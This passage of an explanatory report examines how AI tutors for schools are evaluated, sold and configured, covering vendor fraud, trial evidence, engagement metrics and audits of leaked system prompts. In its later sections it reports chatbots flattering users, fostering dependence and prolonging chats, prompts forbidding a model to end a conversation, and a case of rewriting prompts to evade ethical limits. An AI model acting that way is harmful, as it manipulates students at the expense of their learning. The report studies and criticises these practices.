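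AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with fraud and identity theft that November. They allege that she told investors in 2021 that the company had earned $3.7 million the year before and had New York City's schools as a customer. It had earned about $11,000 and had no contract with New York, according to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty.

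Carvalho promised a task force to examine what went wrong, but 19 months later Keierleber and Moore found no sign of its findings. The FBI searched his home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged when he resigned, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*.

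The AllHere case is weak evidence that vendors undermine good models, because the company collapsed before anyone could measure whether students learned from Ed, and most vendors don't face fraud charges. The case is better evidence of how little proof a large district may require. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, a professor at the University of Southern California, told LAist that nothing showed Ed could produce the academic recovery the district had promised.

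Even after the shutdown, the district said it had "achieved its goal of developing a product" that gave students individualized learning pathways. The vendor could meet that goal without any student learning more.

### Evidence tiers and the 5 percent problem

Some vendors do bring studies. The US has a standard vocabulary for ranking them, from the Every Student Succeeds Act, a federal education law of 2015:

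| Tier | What a product needs |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-run experiment, such as a randomized trial |
| Moderate | At least one well-run study that compares similar groups without assigning them at random |
| Promising | At least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Research that gives a reason to expect a benefit, plus continuing efforts to study the effects |

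For the top three tiers, the study must also find a statistically significant benefit, meaning one larger than chance would usually produce. The tiers help a buyer distinguish a trial from a testimonial, but they rank products by study design rather than by how much they helped. A gain of 0.03 SD can earn the same tier as a gain of 0.3 SD. The definitions also don't distinguish independent studies from ones the vendor paid for.

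Bellwether (2026) recommends the lower two tiers for AI tools that change quickly, arguing that they allow flexibility without compromising on evidence. But relying on the lowest tier does compromise on evidence, because it doesn't require any evidence that anyone has learned from the product. That compromise may sometimes be worth making, since requiring a randomized trial would shut out every new product.

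According to Altavena, the International Society for Technology in Education is building an index that shows whether products are evidence-based. Companies can submit their own research, which the society reviews. The index could save superintendents time, although standards for calling a product "evidence-based" vary widely.

In 2020 Rebecca Wolf and colleagues compared evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal collection of education research. Evaluations that a program's developer had run or commissioned reported substantially larger average effects than independent ones. The researchers also found evidence that differences in program quality didn't fully explain the gap. A company can report larger effects without falsifying data by choosing cooperative schools, giving them extra support, using a test that closely matches its lessons or not publishing disappointing results.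 The evaluations covered many kinds of education programs, so the gap for AI tutors could be larger or smaller.

Vendors can also make a product look better by reporting results only for the students who used it most. Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem" in 2024 because the strongest results for learning software often come from a small minority of heavy users. Those users chose to practice more, so they probably differ from their classmates in motivation or support at home. *One Click Away*, which cites Holt, notes that the median US user of Khan Academy practices for only a few hours a year.

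Suppose a district buys a tutor for 1,000 students and 50 of them use it as recommended. Those 50 finish the year 0.30 SD ahead of similar students, but half of that lead arose because they were already more motivated, so the tutor's effect on them was 0.15 SD. If the other 950 gained nothing, the average gain across all 1,000 students is 0.0075 SD, one fortieth of the 0.30 SD the vendor could advertise.

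School officials sometimes reason the same way. One told LA School Report that the children who used an AI tool for the recommended number of minutes had made progress in phonics. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the progress or that giving it to more children would help them.

### How Sal Khan presented the Tennessee trial

Khan was open about much of this in an August 2026 post about the Tennessee trial. Khan noted the study's independence, gave the smaller estimates, linked to the full paper and acknowledged that students rarely used the AI tutor. The researchers thank Khan Academy staff for guidance and for help obtaining data, but their funding came from research councils, a foundation and a poverty research center.

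Khan also noted, fairly, that the control students in 14 of the 18 schools used other learning software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy added to a district's existing program. This comparison is closer to a real purchasing decision than a comparison with no software.

His choice of 0.14 SD as the main result is harder to defend. *One Click Away* gives these estimates of the gain over a school year:

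| Period | Everyone assigned (SD) | Implied effect of full participation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Year 2 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| Both years | 0.062 | 0.089 |

The middle column shows the intention-to-treat effect, which the researchers divided by the participation rate to get the last column. In Year 2, assigned students spent an average of 61 percent of their terms in the remedial program where the software was used, and 0.084 divided by 0.61 is about 0.14. Participation was below 100 percent mostly because students caught up and left remedial classes, so this isn't an instance of the 5 percent problem. The calculation still compares the randomly assigned groups and doesn't single out the keenest students.

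But Khan described a different calculation, writing that the researchers had "isolated only the students who stayed" for the whole second year. He suggested that the effect might have been even higher if the students who improved fastest had not left. The researchers avoided basing their estimates on that comparison because dropping the students who had caught up would make the program look worse than it was. Their estimate already includes those students, and if they kept benefiting after they left, 0.14 is too high.

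The figure also comes from the better of the two years. Khan blamed the weak first year on enrollment delays and a change of testing system, which is plausible. But chance could easily have produced the difference between the years, and a district buying the product for the first time may also have delays. Over both years, the implied effect of full participation was 0.089 SD.

Khan contrasted the result with a gain of 0.45 SD in India, and explained the gap by the Tennessee students' low starting level and their classmates' use of other software. He left out a third difference, the in-school support provided in the Indian trial. In that trial, described in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) tested support that included protecting practice time, supervising students and coordinating the material with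 teachers. The support raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. A district that bought only the software would have little reason to expect the same gain.

For a buyer, the larger problem may be that the product has changed. Khan wrote that all of Khan Academy's district partners would get the redesigned, more proactive Khanmigo in the 2026–27 school year. An earlier change, in January 2026, made the tutor open automatically, and the researchers detected no difference in how often students messaged it. The full redesign may work better, but the trial didn't test it, because Khan Academy introduced it to districts after the trial's teaching period ended.

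Other AI products have the same problem, because a good trial can take two years and a vendor can replace the model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. The evidence tiers don't require a new study after such a change. A vendor can therefore cite an accurate, independent trial to sell a tutor that behaves quite differently from the one the researchers tested.

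## How usage targets shape product design

Vendors revise their products constantly and need to know whether each revision worked. Usage figures arrive every day, but learning is slow and expensive to measure. A vendor would need to test about 6,300 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 SD between two versions of a tutor. It could see within a week or two whether more students were coming back.

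So even a vendor that cares about learning may end up basing product decisions on usage. Whether this harms students depends on how the vendor increases usage.

### From a target to a feature at Duolingo

Duolingo, a US company that makes a language-learning app, is a useful case because its staff have described the process in detail. Some schools use the app, but most of its users chose it themselves, so Duolingo is better evidence of how companies design products than of what happens in classrooms.

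Duolingo relies on A/B tests, which are randomized trials in which a company gives groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The outcome, though, is usually something the app records anyway.

*How Duolingo reignited user growth*, by the company's former head of product, Mazal, explains how Duolingo chose its main target. By mid-2018 the number of daily users was growing by less than 10 percent a year, and investors were anxious for revenue. Mazal's team grouped everyone who had ever used the app by how recently they had used it, then estimated the daily rates at which people moved between groups. The team simulated raising each rate by 2 percent a quarter for three years while the others stayed constant. Raising the chance that a current user would return the next day affected the number of daily users five times as much as raising any other rate.

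That rate matters so much because its effects compound. If the share of current users who return each day rises from 80 to 90 percent, the average run of daily use doubles from five days to ten.

Duolingo created a team to raise this rate. The team adapted weekly leaderboards from FarmVille 2, a game Mazal had worked on, and time spent on lessons rose by 17 percent. The number of people studying at least an hour a day, five days a week, tripled. The team also noticed that users who reached a streak of ten consecutive days were much less likely to quit. Mazal acknowledged that much of this was selection, since keener people build longer streaks, but the team still tried to improve the streak feature. The first big success was a late-night alert to people about to lose a streak. Over four years the return rate rose by 21 percent and, with help from marketing and other projects, daily users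 increased 4.5-fold.

Mazal reports how these features affected how often people returned and how long they stayed, but not how much of a language they learned. The team did agree not to send more notifications without a strong justification and the chief executive's approval, because Groupon, a discount company, had worn out its customers with emails. This rule protected users from nagging, but its purpose was to keep the notifications effective.

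Duolingo had run 16,000 A/B tests by 2025, according to its co-founder and chief executive, Luis von Ahn, in a Stanford interview introduced by McDowell (2025). Von Ahn said that engagement was starting to be comparable to that of social networks. Lessons had shrunk from 30 minutes in the earliest version to about two minutes. He also said that the company decided to tell people who had ignored five days of reminders that the reminders didn't seem to be working and would stop. He meant this as a courtesy, but it brought many people back because they felt that Duolingo was giving up on them. A company that keeps whatever brings users back can end up using guilt without anyone having planned to.

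These decisions do take learning into account. *Lessons From The Green Owl* (2026), an essay by a Duolingo employee, says the company tries each change on half its users and normally launches it only if it is neutral or positive on most measures. These include how quickly people move through a course and how often they answer correctly. In one test, lowering a character's voice by 5 percent made older users slightly more accurate in listening exercises. The essay says Duolingo "almost never" launches a change that increases engagement but hurts learning. However, people also move faster and answer more accurately when the exercises get easier, so neither measure can replace a test of what they remember.

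The essay also describes an exception to the usual launch rule. Free users of Duolingo once had five "hearts" and lost one for every mistake. The company replaced hearts with "energy," which runs down as people use the app. Active users and subscription sales rose, but total time spent learning fell. Duolingo had decided in advance to accept a small loss, so it launched the change and then ran dozens of further experiments to recover the lost time. The change could be read as putting sales first, though it also stopped penalizing mistakes and let Duolingo offer harder material. Without a measure of what people learned, it is impossible to tell whether the change hurt them.

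### The argument about absent learners

Von Ahn defends engagement by arguing that nobody can teach a learner who has left. In Masters of Scale's *Duolingo's battle for learning in an AI world*, he estimated that an English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish, so putting in the time matters most. He said that engagement and learning "mostly go hand-in-hand." He conceded that Duolingo was probably "teaching a little less" because frustrated users can easily switch to Instagram, but he expected the extra time they spent learning to more than make up for this.

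If a redesign reduces what people learn per hour by 20 percent but doubles the hours they spend, they learn 60 percent more in total. In a classroom where the teacher has set aside 30 minutes, the same redesign may mean 20 percent less learning. Von Ahn made a similar distinction, saying that a classroom can frustrate learners more because they have to be there. But required attendance doesn't guarantee attention. The Tennessee students had scheduled sessions with Khanmigo yet seldom asked it for help, so his argument still partly applies in schools.

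Critics often call Duolingo a game with little learning in it. *Lessons From The Green Owl* responds that teaching people something valuable was the most reliable way to bring them back. That may be true of people who want to speak Spanish, but a student who wants to finish a worksheet may come back to a product because it provides the answers.

A member of the Stanford audience, who had reached day 2,602 of a streak, raised a narrower problem. The user said the streak worked, but it gave them no reason to do more than one quick lesson a day. At two minutes a day, 500 hours of Spanish would take 41 years. A streak can succeed in bringing someone back and still do little for their Spanish.

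The essay also defends leaving out exercises that might help keen learners, such as verb conjugation, on the grounds that a feature that helps 5 people and drives away 95 reduces learning overall. This is reasonable for a voluntary app, but a school vendor that applied the same rule might remove the step in which students explain their reasoning, even though few of them could leave the class.

Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that what users and investors want probably aligns in the long run but not in the short run, though he said he couldn't prove the long-run part. In 2026 he prioritized user growth over revenue growth, and investors reacted badly. A small vendor facing a renewal decision in spring may not be able to wait for the two to align.

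### A vendor with two tasks

The argument about engagement depends on whether the work that raises usage also makes it easier to raise learning. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes this condition precise with a model of a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure and reward than others. MIT Sloan quotes Holmstrom's summary: "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder." For example, teachers whose pay depends mainly on test scores might spend too little time on creativity.

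In a simplified version, a vendor puts effort u into raising usage and effort l into raising learning. It receives b_u for each unit of effort on usage and b_l for each unit of effort on learning. These rewards can include reputation or satisfaction as well as money, so the model applies to nonprofits too. The vendor chooses u and l to maximize:

b_u·u + b_l·l − ½(u² + l²) − k·u·l

The first two terms are the rewards and the rest is the cost. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how each kind of work affects the cost of the other. If k is positive, work on usage raises the cost of work on learning. For example, a vendor that has taught students to expect instant answers will struggle to get them to explain their steps. If k is negative, work on usage lowers the cost of work on learning.

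The vendor increases each kind of effort until the reward for a little more equals its cost:

b_u = u + k·l

b_l = l + k·u

Solving these for the effort on learning gives:

l = (b_l − k·b_u) ÷ (1 − k²)

Suppose the reward for learning is 0.2. The table shows how much effort the vendor puts into learning when the reward for usage is 1, and when a buyer cuts the usage reward to 0.2.

| How the two tasks interact | k | Effort on learning, b_u = 1 | Effort on learning, b_u = 0.2 |
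|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on each other | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |

When the tasks compete and the reward for usage is 1, the formula gives −0.4 for effort on learning. Effort can't be negative, so the vendor puts none into learning. It would work on learning only if the reward for learning exceeded k times the reward for usage, which is 0.5 here.

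The right-hand column shows why the sign of k matters to a buyer. If the tasks compete, cutting the reward for usage leads the vendor to start working on learning. If they complement each other, the same cut more than halves the effort on learning. A district that stopped rewarding usage without knowing which case applied could make its tutor worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used their fuller model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. An employer can also divide the work among people who are paid differently. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* gives the example of paying one teacher a bonus for math scores and another a plain salary to mentor.

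In this model l is the vendor's effort, so students may still learn from practicing even when l is zero. The value of k can also vary among a single vendor's features. A reminder to finish a problem set might make teaching easier, while a button that reveals the answer might make it harder. These values have to come from studies of particular features.

### The streaks trial in Peru

Vendors disagree about streaks. Khan Academy dropped its own because it worried that students would lose motivation when something beyond their control broke a streak. In *Streaks to Success*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first randomized trial of streaks in education.

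The trial used Conecta Ideas, a free math app that gave students 30 exercises a week and told them whether each answer was right. The trial included 60,000 Peruvian students in grades 4 to 6 who had used the app during the previous school year. It ran for six weeks of the summer break in early 2022, when no teacher required the work.

The researchers assigned 24,000 students to a control group that received no messages during those weeks, and 12,000 to each of three other groups, which all received a notification every Monday that new exercises were ready. The generic reminder group received nothing else. On Thursdays, the streak group also received a message about how many weeks in a row they had completed the exercises. The personalized reminder group's Thursday message either encouraged students to finish the exercises or congratulated them on finishing.

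The control row below gives that group's actual percentages. The other rows show how far each group differed from the control group, in percentage points for usage and in standard deviations for test scores. The ranges for test scores come from four ways of analyzing the results.

| Group | Used the app at least once | Weeks active, among those who used it | Exercises attempted | Test score (SD) |
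|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.3% | 31.7% | 1.2% | |
| Streak | +2.8 | +9.4 | +1.2 | +0.13 to 0.17 |
| Personalized reminder | +3.8 | +6.9 | +1.2 | +0.04 to 0.09 |
| Generic reminder | +1.4 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.07 to 0.13 |

Streaks and personalized reminders each roughly doubled the number of exercises students attempted. Reminders got more students to start, while streaks seemed better at keeping them going. There was no sign that broken streaks discouraged students from returning, which had been Khan Academy's worry. But the effects were large only in relative terms, since about 92 percent of the streak group never opened the app during the six weeks.

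The test results are much less certain. Only 1,503 students (2.5 percent) took the final test. The rate was 2.3 percent in the control group and 0.7 percentage points higher in the streak group, so the messages affected who took the test as well as how much students practiced. The test-takers looked similar across groups beforehand, but there were too few of them to rule out differences of up to about 0.14 SD in earlier math scores between some groups, which is about as large as the effect of the streaks. The differences between the three kinds of message could also easily be due to chance.

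Streak students also answered more of the test questions, so a little of their improvement may reflect persistence during the test. The gain was 0.16 to 0.17 SD when blanks counted as wrong and 0.13 to 0.15 SD when only attempted questions counted.

Another comparison gives better evidence that using the app helped. Each week covered one topic, and students didn't know in advance which it would be. Students who logged in during the geometry week, for example, did better on geometry than students who logged in equally often but in other weeks. Across topics, this advantage averaged about 0.15 SD. The researchers found no such advantage on the test students took before the trial.

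In Peru, then, usage and learning probably helped each other, as they did in India when supervised practice time raised both. But the groups had the same exercises and differed only in the messages. A vendor under pressure to raise usage could also make the exercises easier or give away the answers, which the trial didn't test. The Peruvian streak also rewarded finishing a set of 30 exercises, whereas Duolingo's counts any day someone does anything in the app. A school vendor that wants streaks could copy the Peruvian rule.

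### Reflection and satisfaction in programming hints

A vendor can also ask students whether they found the tutor helpful. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) examines how a tutor that asks students to think affects their ratings of it. The two trials ran in 2024 in an online Python course for master's students at the University of Michigan. Students who got stuck could request a hint written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and rate it as helpful or unhelpful.

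In the first trial, which had 34 students, some saw an optional question about their work before the hint, some after, and some not at all. Students rated 54 percent of hints helpful when the question came first and 61 percent when there was no question. With so few students, chance could easily explain the gap.

The second trial compared two versions of a question that students saw before the hint. The open version asked what the bug might be. The directed version also asked how the bug affected the program and how the student might fix it. Sixty-four students received at least one hint. Those who saw the directed version were more likely to propose a fix, but they rated the hints less favorably. If the two versions were equivalent, a difference in ratings this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The two groups were about equally likely to solve the problem on their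 next attempt.

A vendor running this as an A/B test would have seen lower satisfaction and no improvement in success, and would probably have dropped the more demanding question. It's unclear whether that would have been a mistake, because Choi and colleagues didn't test what students could do later without hints. The rating result is also less reliable than it looks. The 381 ratings came from at most 64 people, so they weren't independent. In the second trial, the system also gave students' answers to GPT-4, so the two groups may have received different hints. Master's students who have chosen to study data science may also put up with more effort than a seventh grader would.

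### Usage as a training reward

In all these cases a person decides which version to launch, but training can also build the preference for usage into the software. Von Ahn explained in Acquired's *Why Duolingo Worked* that an AI system at Duolingo learned when to send each person a notification and what to write in it to bring them back. That system controls reminders, but a company could train a tutor's replies in a similar way.

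One route is the preference ratings that developers already use in training. If these included the Michigan ratings, the model might learn to avoid demanding questions without anyone deciding to remove them.

Developers can also reward a model for keeping students engaged. The Socratic tutor in *Beyond Direct Answering* (July 2026) is a small example. Its training data came from Dr. Curious, a service that answers science questions from children aged 8 to 12 in 14 Chinese schools. The researchers looked for features of replies that tended to precede a follow-up question from the child. These included rhetorical questions, analogies, superlatives and invitations to guess. They then built a program that scored new replies from 0 to 1 for such features.

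In the most successful version, the reward was:

reward = 0.4 × increase in cognitive demand + 0.4 × engagement score

An AI judge measured cognitive demand by comparing the kind of thinking in the child's question with the kind in the tutor's reply. Recalling a fact ranked lowest and creating something ranked highest. Engagement and the quality of thinking counted equally toward a reply's score. For each prompt, the tutor wrote eight replies, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

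The resulting tutor led a simulated child to state the right idea, without giving it away, on 19 of 30 test questions, up from 15 before this stage of training. The gain is modest and the test was small. The researchers never trained a version without the engagement score, so the score may have helped, done nothing or done harm. Unlike many real pupils, the simulated children also had no worksheet to finish and no other app to open.

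Good teachers ask questions and draw analogies, so this reward is less worrying than one based on minutes of use. But a child may ask a follow-up question because a reply was confusing. Superlatives might also be linked to follow-ups only because children like asking about the biggest and fastest things. A tutor trained on that link could learn to exaggerate, and a vendor that checked only whether conversations got longer might consider the result a success.

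### Flattery, follow-ups and characters

A chatbot can also keep people talking by what it says. Suppose a student works out that 3/4 ÷ 1/2 is 3/2. The tutor could confirm the answer and let the student go, or it could say the student has a gift for fractions and offer to reveal a trick that hardly anyone knows. The trick might be an excellent next lesson, or it might only keep the student on the product for another ten minutes.

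Designers use the term "dark patterns" for features that steer people into things they might not otherwise do, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to chatbots and includes tactics that prolong a conversation. The researchers showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority or pried into private matters. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or regarded them as normal. Some preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting or convenient.

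The study was small and covered general chatbots, but it gives schools a reason to be cautious about students' opinions. If people comparing two replies side by side can miss flattery, a class trying out a tutor for a week probably will too, and may rate the tutor higher because of it.

Shi and colleagues define these patterns by their effect on users, whatever the company intended, because a model can learn manipulative behavior in training. In tests by Hazra and colleagues, GPT-5-mini often encouraged dependence or attachment with no vendor involved. It is therefore hard to know whether to blame a tutor's flattery on the vendor's wishes, the developer's training or both.

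Giving software a character can make it more compelling. When Duolingo made its owl mascot the app's icon, every notification began to look like a message from the owl. Von Ahn said at Stanford that the company hadn't realized it was giving the owl a voice. A message about giving up on the user would probably have less effect if it came from a calendar app. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users seemed vulnerable. A tutor trained this way could agree with the upset students who most need correction.

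But a patient AI partner can also help people practice. When Duolingo offered to pair learners with each other for conversation, only about 5 percent took part, according to von Ahn. Most people didn't want to speak to a stranger in a language they were still learning. A shy student might practice an explanation with an AI character before giving it to the class.

The same offer to continue can help a student learn in one lesson and merely prolong the chat in another, so counting these offers doesn't show which purpose they serve. A trial could give two groups of students the same tutor, switch off unprompted follow-ups for one group, and then test both groups without the tutor. If the follow-ups lengthened conversations but didn't improve scores, they would serve only the usage target. Some cases are clearer. Auditors have found system prompts that forbid the model to end a chat, and those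 instructions come from the product's designers rather than the model.

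## How vendors and schools change a model's behavior through its configuration

A vendor can add one line to the system prompt instructing the model never to end a chat. The vendor also chooses the default mode, what materials the model can read, what a filter blocks and which model the product uses. A school can often change some of these settings after it buys the product.

Suppose a seventh grader types, "A jacket costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before? I got $48." The answer is $50, since 20 percent off $50 leaves $40. The student added 20 percent of the sale price instead of 20 percent of the original price.

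### The deployer's controls

Each control could change what happens next:

| Control | What the deployer sets | What it could change for the jacket question |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Whether the tutor gives the answer, offers a hint or asks the student to check $48 |
| Modes and defaults | Which version of the tutor opens first, and whether students can switch | How many clicks separate the student from a full solution |
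| Attached materials | Textbook pages, the teacher's method, an answer key | Whether the tutor explains discounts the way the class learned them |
| Filters | Software that blocks or replaces messages | Whether a reply containing "$50" reaches the student |
| Model choice | Which developer's model, and how large a one | Whether the tutor works out where $48 came from |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the vendor's own examples | What the tutor does when no instruction covers the case |

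The controls can work against each other. A vendor can write a careful system prompt about hints and then put a "show solution" button beside the chat. An attached answer key helps a weak model mark the student's work correctly, but the model may also repeat the answer to the student.

A district may use these controls for different reasons than a vendor does. Officials probably have more to fear from one shocking reply than from a year of unhelpful ones, so they may ask for strict filters. A filter that blocks the word "drug" would also block a math problem about drug dosages.

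Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it isn't strictly configuration, but a vendor can use it for the same purposes. It is also harder to inspect, because there is no instruction to read. If a vendor fine-tunes a tutor on the replies students liked best, the tutor might give the $50 at once, regardless of the system prompt.

Money most directly affects which model a vendor chooses. Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 student licenses at $15 a year, and each student sends 20 messages a week for 36 weeks. The vendor takes in $15,000 and handles 720,000 messages. If a strong model costs 1 cent per message, the vendor spends $7,200 on it. A model at a tenth of the price would cost $720.

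A vendor that charges a flat fee per license therefore has a reason to keep conversations short. Helping the student find the mistake in the jacket problem might take six messages, while giving the answer takes one. This incentive counteracts the temptation to prolong chats, but it doesn't favor good teaching either. It should weaken as models get cheaper to run.

### One question under two system prompts

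A vendor that cared mainly about learning might write a system prompt like this invented one:

> Ask students how they got their answer. If it is wrong, help them find a way to check it before you explain anything. Give one hint at a time. After two failed attempts, show a worked example with different numbers. When a student can solve a similar problem alone, tell them they are done.

A vendor that cared mainly about usage might write this one:

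> Keep students feeling successful. Be quick and warm, and never leave anyone stuck. Start with praise. End every reply with something fun to do next. Don't suggest taking a break.

Following the learning prompt, the tutor might ask the student to take 20 percent off $48 and see whether that gives $40. It gives $38.40, so the arithmetic shows the student that the answer is wrong. The tutor could then ask, "20 percent of what?"

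Following the usage prompt, the tutor might praise the student for getting close, explain that $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50, and offer a round of discount puzzles. This reply is correct and friendly, finishes the problem faster, and would probably get a better rating from the student.

The usage version might teach some students well, because the explanation is sound and the puzzles give them practice. Only a trial comparing configurations could settle how much each version teaches. The usage prompt would be hard to object to in a procurement meeting, because a kind teacher could have written almost every line of it. It contains no instruction to harm anyone or give away answers, but the model would give them away because that is the quickest way to leave no student stuck.

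### What developers let deployers do

Model developers publish rules on how far deployers can change a model's behavior. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. (The Spec uses "developer" for a business that builds on OpenAI's models, which in a school product is the deployer.) According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both sets of limits.

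OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the spec in 2024, ranks a deployer's instructions above a user's requests when the two conflict. It illustrates this ranking with a tutoring example in which the deployer tells the model to give a ninth grader hints and not the full solution.

Without that rule, any student could get a patient tutor to hand over answers by asking. But the rule also protects the usage prompt. If a student asked the tutor to stop suggesting games, the request would conflict with a standing instruction to suggest them. And OpenAI doesn't want the model to resolve that conflict by its own judgment of what is good for the student. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

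On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: loyalty to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty and openness, human agency, and care for those affected. According to Newsroom America, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to what a tutor does. However, OpenAI added this guidance as a default, which the model follows unless someone with the authority to change it does so. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted deployers and users to have as much control as possible within its boundaries. A vendor can therefore probably tell the model to give complete solutions without breaking any rule.

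The update may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A tutor designed to increase usage is a difficult case, because no single conversation does a student much harm. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI said its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

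The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent document for Claude, sets a clearer limit. A business can restrict or adjust how Claude helps, but it can't direct Claude to work against the users it is talking to. Anthropic also wrote that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, unless they have said they want to improve. A seventh grader with a worksheet rarely says so, and a model would need some judgment to infer that wish from the school setting.

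Both companies have extra rules about minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified what counts as an appropriate relationship between a teenager and a model, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That could matter for a tutor that poses as a friend, although many middle school students are under 13. Anthropic has limited its consumer app to adults and asked organizations that offer Claude to minors to add safeguards, such as age checks and content filters. These rules mostly concern safety, and both jacket prompts could comply with them.

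### What auditors found in real system prompts

Vendors rarely publish their system prompts, so outsiders rely mostly on leaks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited leaked and published prompts from 88 commercial AI products. The audit, released in July, looked for instructions that protect users or work against them in eight areas:

- honesty about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
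- safe use of tools
- users' control and freedom from manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

The review had three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 first picked out relevant passages and proposed a label for each. Six trained people then removed labels that the text didn't support and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the results and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed, so the count of problematic instructions is probably an underestimate.

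Of the 88 products, 34 (38.6 percent) had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. These problematic instructions accounted for only 74 of 2,420 labels. The share of products with at least one fell from 67 percent among those from the first quarter of 2025 to 29 percent among those from the last quarter. Only 21 products (23.9 percent) had protective instructions in all eight areas, and 14 of those were general-purpose chatbots.

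Label counts also varied widely by organization. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones, while Venice's, at the other extreme, averaged 2 protective and 3 problematic.

The 38.6 percent figure includes many problems other than vendors putting engagement ahead of users. The most common problems concerned users' control and affected 18.2 percent of products. Many of these products were coding assistants and other agents whose instructions let them act without asking first, which may be risky but is unrelated to keeping people talking.

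The audit did find instructions of that kind. One prompt required the model to steer the conversation to new topics without being asked and never let its answer end the conversation. Another read, "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." The experts classed this second instruction among 29 borderline passages, which Lin and colleagues excluded from the 38.6 percent. That figure therefore includes many instructions with little relevance to tutoring and leaves out some highly relevant ones.

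Lin and colleagues don't name education as a product category, so any school products in their sample would fall into a catch-all group of specialized applications. Leaked prompts can also be incomplete or out of date, though the researchers checked with the people who collected them and compared copies from different collections. The audit judged only the text of the instructions, not how the models responded to them.

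An audit of school products by the same criteria could still miss bad tutoring, because learning isn't one of the eight areas. The audit cites "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less" as an example of an instruction that protects users. That is good advice for a coding assistant, but a tutor that followed it would just give students the answers they asked for. The auditors also skipped instructions that define a product's basic function, because they considered these design decisions. If a homework app's basic function is to supply solutions, auditors would therefore skip its most important instruction. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts before release. For schools, such a review would need a criterion about teaching.

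Most of a typical system prompt is practical instruction rather than guidance about values. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the words of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by purpose. About 58 percent of the words concerned tools and procedures, such as how to run a search or edit a file. Another 12 percent covered formatting and style, and about 5 percent covered safety. The prompts also contained 639 emphatic rules about using tools, with words like "NEVER" or "CRITICAL," and 56 about harmful content.

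These proportions are rough because the sorting program correctly labeled 35 of 48 test passages, and the collection again has no category for education. But they suggest that a school with a tutor's prompt might have to read several thousand words about calculators and fraction formatting to find the two lines that determine how the tutor teaches.

A vendor could also publish only the flattering part of a prompt. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, with 35 percent on safety, while the leaked ones averaged about 20,200 words, with 9 percent on safety. Most of the additional text was about tools, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding anything bad. But someone who read only the published prompts would get the wrong idea of what the model receives.

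Thousands of words in the long prompts also change from one release to the next. Some bad tutoring may come from old instructions that nobody remembered to remove. For example, a vendor might add "give hints only" but leave in an older instruction to "always answer fully".

### Whether models follow a self-interested instruction

A bad instruction matters only if the model follows it, and a well-aligned model might refuse, though that isn't guaranteed. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which a court imprisoned two people who had rewritten an AI companion's system prompts to get around its ethical limits. Experiments better show how often models follow milder requests.

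*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested favoring certain airlines, which paid the site a commission, but did not require it, so a model could decline without disobeying. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

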